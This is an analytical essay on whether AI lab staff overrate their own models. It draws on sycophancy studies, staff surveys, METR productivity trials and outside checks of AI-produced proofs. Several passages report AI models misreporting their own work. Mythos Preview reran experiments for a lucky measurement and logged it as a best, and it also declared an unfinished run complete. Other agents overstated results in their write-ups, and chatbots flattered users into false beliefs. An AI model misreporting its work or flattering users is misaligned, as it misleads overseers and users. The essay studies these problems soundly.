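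Reading a number off an instrument doesn't fully protect scientists from one another's influence. In about 1915 the American physicist Samuel Barnett measured a magnetic property of the electron and got 2.0 in one set of experiments and 2.3 in another. Today's value is about 2. But Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas had expected 1 and reported 1.02. When Barnett heard of their result, he repeated his experiments and got between 1.1 and 1.4.

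Staff at an AI lab who feel that a new model "just seems smarter" could be making the same error as the people who reported seeing N-rays, because they know which model they are using and what their colleagues think of it. This error is much less likely when they check whether a program the model wrote passes its tests, although they still choose which tests to run and when to stop looking for mistakes.

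### When the model agrees with its user

Insiders talk to the model as well as to one another. Chatbots tend to tell users they are right, which researchers call sycophancy. This happens partly because developers train chatbots on human ratings, and people often give higher ratings to answers they agree with.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with a chatbot left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs, such as having made a fundamental discovery in mathematics. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes a Stanford University study of 19 real conversations, in which the chatbots often put users' delusional ideas in a positive light and dismissed evidence against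 them. Such cases show how a spiral develops, but not how common it is or how many of these people would have become deluded without a chatbot.

To find out whether flattery alone could produce a spiral, Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who is an ideal Bayesian, meaning someone who revises their credences exactly as the rules of probability require. Suppose this user is an engineer with an idea for training models which, unknown to them, doesn't work. They start at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

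1. The engineer tells the chatbot whether they think the idea works. The higher their credence, the more likely they are to say yes.
2. The chatbot finds two facts that bear on the idea. Each has a 40% chance of being favourable, because the idea is bad. If the idea were good, the chance would be 60%.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two facts at random. A flattering one reports whatever best supports the engineer's latest opinion, and may make it up.
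4. The engineer assumes that the chatbot chose at random, so a favourable fact multiplies their odds by 1.5 and an unfavourable one divides them by 1.5.

For each level of flattery, Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with one that always flattered and could invent facts. Even a chatbot that flattered in only a tenth of its replies raised the rate significantly.

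A flattering chatbot can mislead the engineer without saying anything false. Both facts about the bad idea are unfavourable 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the chatbot has a true favourable fact to report the other 64% of the time. The table shows how often the engineer hears something favourable about the bad idea.

| | Impartial chatbot | Truthful chatbot that always flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer says the idea works | 40% | 64% |
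| Engineer says it doesn't | 40% | 16% |

The engineer expects favourable facts 60% of the time from a good idea and 40% of the time from a bad one. If they keep defending the bad idea, they get favourable facts 64% of the time, so it looks like a good one.

The outcome depends heavily on the first few rounds. While the engineer is undecided, they voice doubts in about half the rounds, and the chatbot supports those too. On average this moves them towards the truth. With these numbers, the effect reverses above about 71% credence, because the engineer then defends the idea so often that an average round makes them surer of it. An early surplus of three favourable facts is enough to take them from 50% to 77%.

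The engineer does the arithmetic correctly throughout but wrongly assumes that the chatbot picked its facts at random, as an impartial source would. This is like mistaking a colleague's best transcript for a typical one, except that the chatbot makes a new selection every round to suit what the engineer has just said.

Warning users about flattery reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In a second set of simulations, the user knew that the chatbot might flatter and tried to work out how often it did. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common with a chatbot that flattered in 10% to 50% of its replies than with an impartial one. When the chatbot flattered more often than that, the user usually noticed and stopped trusting it. Among warned users, a chatbot that flattered by selecting true facts caused more spirals than one that made things up, probably because selective truth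 is harder to detect.

By the rules of probability, someone who starts at 50%, reasons perfectly and knows how often chatbots flatter will reach 99% confidence in a false claim in at most about one conversation in a hundred. The alarming figures therefore apply to users who think the chatbot is impartial. Real people may do worse than this ideal even after they become suspicious. Chandra and colleagues mention two users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

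### Tests on real people

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people recruited online to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The first set was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot what they thought the rule was, rated how likely they were to be right, and received another example. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" would learn nothing from 8-10-12 but would see from 2-8-14 that they were wrong.

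In an experiment where participants used a chatbot while trying to discover a rule, 29.5% succeeded when the chatbot gave random examples that obeyed the rule. With an ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 5.9% succeeded, no better than the 8.4% who did so with a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. The ordinary version also raised people's confidence about as much as flattering versions did.

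Praise mattered less than the choice of examples. The rule was found by 11.8% of participants whose chatbot was instructed to praise their thinking, about twice the share with the ordinary version. The gap between ordinary and random examples may be somewhat exaggerated, because more people dropped out of the random group and those who stayed may have been more determined.

Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also came to think more highly of their own intelligence and rated the flattering answers as better.

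### Researchers who ask a model about their own ideas

An engineer who asks a model whether a research idea is promising is doing much the same thing as Batista and Griffiths's participants. But neither their experiment nor the simulations tested professional researchers judging their own work or staff using an unreleased model, so the claim that the effect also occurs among lab staff is an inference.

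There are good reasons to expect the effect to be weaker in an AI lab. Participants in the number game typically spent about five minutes on it and could test a guess only through the chatbot. An engineer can run the experiment, and a mathematician can use a proof-checker, whose result doesn't depend on what the mathematician hopes. AI researchers also know about sycophancy, so they are more like the warned user than the naive one.

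These protections don't help much in judging whether an idea is important or whether a model will change the world. An insider may discuss such questions with the model for months before any result could contradict its answers. The model might also make colleagues' errors more alike. If ten of them separately ask it whether their project matters and each gets an encouraging answer, they will bring ten favourable opinions from the same source to their next meeting. The model is a poor substitute for an outsider because its answers depend on the same company's training and on how each insider frames the question.

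### Which of these conditions a lab shares

An AI lab shares the first three conditions below, at least in part. The other three make errors easier to correct, and they were absent or weak in most of the cases above.

| Condition | In the research | At an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Reported in most cases of folie à deux | Partial: staff can't show outsiders the model, but they have friends, families and the internet |
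| Closeness | Nearly all the later pairs were partners or close relatives | Weaker: colleagues may work long hours together, but few depend on one another as spouses do |
| Respected leaders | Blondlot's reputation, and Einstein's result, probably influenced other physicists | Strong: staff know what their chief scientists think |
| Measurable results | N-ray observers relied mostly on their eyes | Strong for tasks with a checkable answer, weak for a model's importance or danger |
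| Rivals | Physicists elsewhere tried to find N-rays and failed | Strong after release, weak before it, because rivals can't use the model |
| People who leave and talk | Some of Martin's followers walked out, but the book still misled readers for decades | Real but limited: former staff speak to the press, though confidentiality agreements may restrict what they can reveal |

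## What staff reported and what measurements found

People's impressions of a few AI models can now be compared with measurements. Most of the impressions come from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Most of the measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and from OpenAI's records of its researchers' work.

### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

Before announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked 18 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding (the software and tools around a model). Staff found it worse than a junior colleague at managing vague week-long tasks and checking its own work, among other things.

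Anthropic called these answers consistent with the model not being a replacement for a junior researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz objected, correctly, that they are also consistent with the model being one. The survey is still some evidence that the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job, because if it could, more than one of the 18 people asked would probably have noticed. But the sample is so small that, even if Anthropic had picked the 18 at random, the share of all staff who thought the model was already a replacement could plausibly have been anywhere from under 1% to about 27%.

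Anthropic described reports from internal users as "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable", but used them because many of its tests had reached their ceiling. Mythos Preview beat the thresholds for top human performance on all of the automated research tasks that Anthropic had designed to show what models could not yet do. On a task to speed up the training of a language model, a fourfold speed-up corresponded to four to eight hours of skilled human work. Mythos Preview averaged a speed-up of 52 times. Outside testers have a similar problem with public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

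Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and observed their work. The officer concluded that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic conceded that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement. The employees had also been talking to one another, so it is hard to tell how many independent observations the judgement rests on.

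### What changed under further questioning

Anthropic suspected that the Mythos Preview numbers would have fallen if it had questioned respondents further, but it did not follow up as it had for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the Opus 4.6 survey, five of the 16 staff gave an answer other than "unlikely within three months", with "unlikely" defined on the form as a chance below 50%. Anthropic messaged those five directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model qualified.

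METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five respondents never answered the question directly, and that Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. It also lists problems with the survey form. The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to just under 50%. The introduction told staff that the survey would help to rule a high risk level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead staff to understate what the model could do.

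Anthropic also followed up only the answers that implied high risk, which can bias a count even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose four of 16 people think a model could do the job and twelve don't, and a quarter of each group gives the wrong answer because they misread the question. Three of the four say yes, and so do three of the twelve. If the company checks only the yes answers, it removes the three mistaken ones but misses the person who mistakenly said no, so it counts three people instead of four.

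The fall from five to none, or at most one, could mean that first impressions of Opus 4.6 were too generous, or that the follow-up led respondents to lower their answers. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure in them. Anthropic could distinguish the two explanations by following up with a random half of the respondents, regardless of their first answers.

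METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied largely on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used the model for months with no credible reports that it had automated a risky field of science. Staff can be right even if the survey of their views is poor, but an unreleased model, such as Mythos Preview in April, has no record of public use to check those views against.

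### Four times as productive?

Anthropic has also asked staff to estimate how much a model speeds up their work. In November 2025 the LessWrong user wunan highlighted the estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and quoted Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected the estimates were inflated.

| Model | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Heavy users | How much does it speed you up? | Median 2 times, mean over 3 times |
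| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | Could it replace a junior researcher within three months? | Five did not say "unlikely"; after follow-up, 15 said "unlikely" and one gave no direct answer |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 staff | Could it replace a junior researcher? | One said yes, four gave it a 50% chance with three months' work; no follow-up |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Technical staff | How much more productive are you than with no AI? | Geometric mean about 4 times |

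The table's November and April figures are not directly comparable, because the surveys covered different groups of staff and Anthropic averaged the answers differently. The choice of average alone could produce an apparent doubling in productivity. For example, if three people report speed-ups of 2, 2 and 16 times, their median is 2 but their geometric mean (the cube root of 2 × 2 × 16) is 4.

In a May 2026 system card, Anthropic avoided some of these difficulties by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview, and concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond it. If the company had misjudged Mythos Preview in April, this comparison would not have revealed the mistake.

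### Discoveries that shrank

In the first weeks of internal use, some people at Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found a real contribution, but one that was smaller or of a different kind than people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. In others, the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit.

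This is the closest thing on record to a check on what insiders believed about a model before its release, and it found that they had overrated it. But claims that stand out tend to look smaller when checked, even if people's judgements are right on average. Suppose a model makes 100 contributions of the same modest size, and staff overrate some and underrate others at random. The ones they announce as major will be those they overrated. Anthropic acknowledged that following up only positive claims biased its picture. It also did not report how each claim arose, so a claim may have come from one enthusiastic researcher misreading a result, or from colleagues exaggerating it as they repeated it.

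The episode also shows a lab correcting itself. Anthropic published the smaller estimates six weeks after staff began using the model.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The clearest evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. For each of 246 tasks in the developers' own projects, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

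The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size was very uncertain, but the 20% saving the developers believed in was still far outside that range. Specialists in economics and machine learning, whom METR had also asked for forecasts, expected savings of 39% and 38% respectively, which were even further from the result. People outside a group are not automatically better judges, especially if they have read the same enthusiastic reports.

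The slowdown result is now out of date, because it concerned the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI seemed most useful, and it can't show whether those developers were right about how useful AI was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged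 some people from joining. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, found speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context.

METR's latest study design gives everyone the same task, so participants can't withhold tasks they would hate to do without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR randomly gave each person either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot tested only one task and had no group without AI.

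Newer measurements are closer to what developers had been reporting. AI very probably speeds up much of their work today, but no trial has reliably measured by how much. The 2025 trial is still a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates of the speedup.

### Faster coding and faster research

An engineer who is right about how much faster they write code can still be wrong about how much faster their lab makes progress. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, the researcher Thomas Kwa uses a standard economic formula to show why. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. Researchers split their time between coding and everything else, such as choosing ideas and interpreting results. If β is the share of time they spent on coding before AI, and AI makes coding g times faster, research as a whole speeds up by

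U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here σ measures how well extra code can substitute for other work. At 0 it can't substitute at all, and researchers need both in fixed proportions. Suppose they used to spend half their time on coding, and AI makes it eight times faster:

| Substitution (σ) | Speed-up of research (U) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times |
| 1 (the limit of the formula) | 2.8 times |
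| 2 | 4.5 times |

Nobody knows the right value of σ for AI research, so the same experience of coding could go with very different effects on progress. Data from ordinary software firms suggest that work other than coding limits how much they produce. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity but that finished software increased by less. After firms adopted AI agents, reviewers took longer on each piece of code and sent more code back.

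People may also mean different things by "productive", so when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, it asked separately about speed and about value to the respondent, their team or its leadership. Someone who builds a chart in five minutes instead of an hour has gained a lot of speed, but little value if they would never have bothered to build it by hand.

In April, Anthropic similarly distinguished individual productivity from the pace of AI progress. It took seriously its staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain, but calculated that this would less than double the pace, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thought doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

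*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a later 11-week assessment that METR carried out inside Anthropic and finished in October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The overall estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

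METR's assessment gives some outside support to insiders' belief that there was a real acceleration. But its evidence included staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees, so it relied partly on the impressions it might confirm.

### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, succeed at the work its researchers give them. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing complex code for inference, which means running a trained model.

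An engineer who mostly monitors training runs would see the agents succeed about four times in five, while one who writes inference code would see them succeed one time in four. Both could misjudge the model in general by extrapolating from accurate impressions of their own work. If the first engineer talks more, or sits closer to the chief executive, the company's shared impression of the model will be too favorable. OpenAI could test for this by asking staff to predict the success rate for each kind of task before they see the results.

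A rising success rate can also be misleading, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If monitoring and inference code were the only two kinds of work, an overall rate of 46% would mean that 39% of the tasks were monitoring. If researchers then delegated more of what agents do well, and monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, the rate would rise to 63% without any improvement in the model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) shows that the mix did change during the year and that monitoring was among the uses that grew notably.

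According to the September document, an AI classifier decided whether each task in OpenAI's earlier figures had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. Those cases may well have included more failures than the rest. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI called its methods preliminary and wrote that the findings matched the impression of many staff that agents were speeding up research.

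That match would be more convincing if someone outside OpenAI had done the measuring. OpenAI's staff chose the tasks, built the classifier and decided what to publish, and they already believed that the agents were helping. Their figures are still much better evidence than a poll of staff, because each figure is based on many tasks whose outcomes can contradict what staff expected. An outside group could test the classifier by judging a random sample of the same tasks, including the uncertain ones.

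### When the model reports on its own work

Staff often learn how an agent's experiment went from the agent's own summary. The research group Epoch AI found in October 2026 that such summaries can be too favourable. Its paper *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method.

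Anthropic had found similar faults in Mythos Preview, including two reports that overstated results. After one optimisation task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded an unusually fast run as a new best, although its notes gave a slower figure as the stable one. In another session, it mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run was complete.

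Suppose an agent announces success after 90% of its successes and 45% of its failures. The announcement is twice as likely if the experiment worked as if it failed, so a researcher who thought the experiment had a 20% chance of having worked should raise that estimate to 33%. If the researcher assumes that the agent announces success after only 10% of failures, the likelihood ratio becomes 9 and the estimate rises to 69%.

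Lab staff could make this mistake every day. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour, so its staff can't have examined everything the agents did. Colleagues who compare notes may also mistake one model's habit of exaggeration for good news from several projects. This habit could persuade sceptics too because, unlike a chatbot's flattery, it doesn't depend on what the reader already believes.

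The danger is greatest where nobody checks the result independently. A proof-checker provides such a check for the mathematical results of unreleased models. Nobody has measured how much agents' summaries influence opinion in a lab, or how often staff check those summaries against the underlying data.

### Personal misjudgement or group influence?

None of these studies measures how much colleagues' influence raises confidence. The METR developers judged their own work on their own projects, and each could have made the same mistake without meeting another developer. The Anthropic surveys recorded what staff thought after weeks of using a model and talking about it, so they can't separate the effect of use from the effect of discussion. Even a perfect measurement of the model would show only that staff were wrong, not what caused the error.

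A lab could find out with an experiment during the first days of access to a new model:

1. Staff state their credence in 20 claims about what the model can do, each of which a later test will settle.
2. All of them receive the same set of transcripts and test results, including the failures.
3. The lab randomly assigns half of them to discuss the material in groups and the other half to study it alone for the same length of time.
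4. Everyone privately states their credences again, and people outside the lab run the tests.

Suppose that staff who studied the material alone rated its claims 65% likely on average, staff who also discussed it rated them 80% likely, and half of the claims turned out true. The staff who discussed it would be overconfident by 30 points, 15 from individual misjudgement and 15 from discussion. If discussion had instead moved the average closer to 50%, it would have reduced their overconfidence.

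Such an experiment needs many groups as well as many people, because members of a group influence one another. If 100 people discuss the material in ten groups of ten, and opinions within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 people provide about as much information as 18 independent people. The lab would also have to stop the people working alone from talking about the model, which it could hardly do for more than a few days.

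A lab could study slower effects by giving teams access in a random order, a few weeks apart. Teams still waiting would hear their colleagues talk about the model without being able to try it. If their credences rose, the cause would have to be what they heard. Some of the rise might be justified, since colleagues also pass on real evidence. The later tests would show whether the waiting teams had become more accurate or only more confident.

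## What happened when outsiders checked the labs' claims

Outsiders can check what a lab announces about a model, but not what its staff privately believe. The table lists ten claims by OpenAI, Anthropic or their staff from August 2025 to November 2026. Several concern open problems in mathematics, including some posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

| Date | Claim | Could the public use the model? | Who checked | Time taken | Result |
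|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 is like a PhD-level expert | From launch day | Users and testers | Days | Disputed |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 solved ten unsolved Erdős problems | Yes | The mathematician who lists the problems | Days at most | Wrong: the answers were already in print |
| Feb 2026 | Six of ten "First Proof" answers are probably correct | No | The problems' authors and other mathematicians | Under a week | OpenAI gave up one of the six |
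| Apr 2026 | Mythos Preview can find and exploit flaws in all major operating systems and browsers | Selected partners only | Software maintainers, UK AI Security Institute | Slow, because most flaws were still secret | Partly confirmed |
| May 2026 | The unit distance conjecture is false | No | Nine mathematicians | Done before the announcement | Correct |
| Jul 2026 | An attack halves the key strength of HAWK, a signature scheme | Selected partners only | HAWK's designers | One day | They withdrew HAWK |
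| Aug 2026 | At least 67.2% of zeta zeros lie on Riemann's line | No | Two specialists | Done before the announcement | Correct |
| Oct 2026 | 722 manuscripts solve or advance 372 problems | No | OpenAI and its readers | One day for the first errors | Three withdrawn, 14 revised |
| Oct 2026 | Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists | Not stated | A committee of five | About a month | Correct, but poorly credited |
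| Nov 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis is true | No | Lean and Mathlib communities | One day | Correct |

### Claims that shrank or fell

On 12 October 2025 the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck posted that GPT-5 had "solved" an Erdős problem by finding that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim then grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Weil's post implied that all ten solutions were new, although Bubeck had made clear that the one he described was old.

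Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). On the website, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil's post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

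This is a rare public example of a claim growing as people repeat it, though loose wording may explain it better than sincere belief. According to The Decoder, Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had contributed but used the phrase "found solutions", which can mean either working out an answer or looking one up. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom could correct it by explaining what "open" meant, without testing the model.

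The staff had exaggerated what GPT-5 had done, but something close to their claim soon came true. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Bubeck says that ChatGPT and internal models have since produced more than ten new solutions worth publishing.

The next correction concerned a model that OpenAI was still training. On 5 February 2026, 11 mathematicians published ten research problems, called First Proof, and kept the answers secret for nine days. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) quotes James Lee, a researcher there, who found it "incredible to watch a model get tangibly smarter day by day" as it solved more of the problems. OpenAI posted its ten attempts on 14 February. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of them had a high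 chance of being correct. By 20 February OpenAI had concluded from outside comments that one of the six, its answer to problem 2, was wrong.

One failure in six doesn't show that OpenAI was overconfident. Pachocki didn't put a number on "a high chance". If it meant that each answer was 80% likely to be correct, and the errors were independent, there was a 74% chance that at least one of the six would fail. At 95%, that chance was 26%. Mathematicians had also not finished checking the other five answers.

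First Proof also showed that a confident tone is poor evidence that a proof is correct. When the organisers themselves tried the ten problems on AI models, the models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. The wrong proofs were as confident as the right ones, so a confident tone had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, so the three results were not independent. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof.

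Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts would be an error rate of 0.4%, but outsiders can't have read them all closely in a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected readers would find more errors.

### Claims that held up

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows barely faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

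Nine outside mathematicians had already checked the proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) present a simpler and somewhat more general version that they verified themselves. OpenAI had asked them for this companion paper, but one of the nine, Thomas Bloom, had publicly contradicted OpenAI seven months earlier. His approval is stronger evidence because he had shown that he was willing to object.

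People OpenAI had not chosen could also check the published proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a translation of it into 14,831 lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. That translation and a separate one of about 33,000 lines both assume the same two results from earlier papers. They therefore support each other on everything except those two results, where a mistake would affect both.

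In August, Anthropic announced a result about the Riemann zeta function, a formula closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and an unreleased research version of Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. Anthropic had two of its own mathematicians study the work, produced a Lean proof, and asked two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, to examine the paper.

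Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who thought the result seemed to supply a "new real idea" but saw no way for such approaches to prove the hypothesis. Even showing that 100% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis would not prove it, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros can make up 0% of the total. Anthropic had also said that it did not expect a proof from these techniques, and Maynard praised its announcement for avoiding hype. Here the lab's public confidence roughly matched an independent expert's.

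Three months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote only that he believed he had found a proof, and admitted he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it. Conrey, who had reviewed the August paper, told the news agency AFP that he "really did not see this coming at all". The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof.

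The quantum Yang–Mills proof took longer to check. Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' account of the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI claimed to have proved that the quantum version is mathematically well defined. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4 gravitons, 2026), a physicist's blog post, dates the announcement to the last week of October. On 25 November, a committee of five reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the proof had passed their tests, which they had first had to make harder.

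### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have so many steps that people leave the checking to a computer. In Lean, an author writes a theorem's statement and proof as code, and the program rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules.

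Mathematics is the easiest place to get outside feedback on an unreleased model, because outsiders need only the proof and the company can keep the model secret. The outcome of the check also doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how much money is at stake or how excited everyone is. Unlike the physicists who reported N-rays, a proof checker has no expectations that could distort the result.

People still have to use it properly, particularly if an AI wrote the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, sets out what they need to ask, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the answers for Alpöge's proof:

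1. **Is the statement right?** Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The code lets a, b and c be zero, which makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge used a statement that was already in Mathlib and that experts had vetted.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines and got the same raw proof.
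3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers accepted it, including some that other people had written in different programming languages.

The number of checkers matters because Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through, and separately written checkers are unlikely to share it. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof also come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false proof.

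Practical obstacles can still make outsiders depend on the lab. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the lab's 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores. So many people compiled the code for the Riemann proof that nobody had to rely on Anthropic's hardware.

Outside readers can also find errors quickly without Lean. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes another draft that appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Its author, who wrote it without AI, claimed to prove a more general form of the hypothesis. Within hours, readers using several AI models reported problems in it.

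### What Lean leaves open

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main claim. Xena counted 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that had Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. A reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code should therefore have been about 87% confident that the code addressed the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved more than that. None of the three withdrawn papers had any Lean code.

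On 3 November, while checking that the definitions in the code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, Douglas and colleagues on the Yang–Mills committee found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. A computer could confirm that the proof was valid, but specialists had to check whether it proved what OpenAI had announced.

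Lean doesn't test whether a result is new. If someone had translated GPT-5's ten Erdős answers into Lean, any correct ones would have passed, even though other people had found them first.

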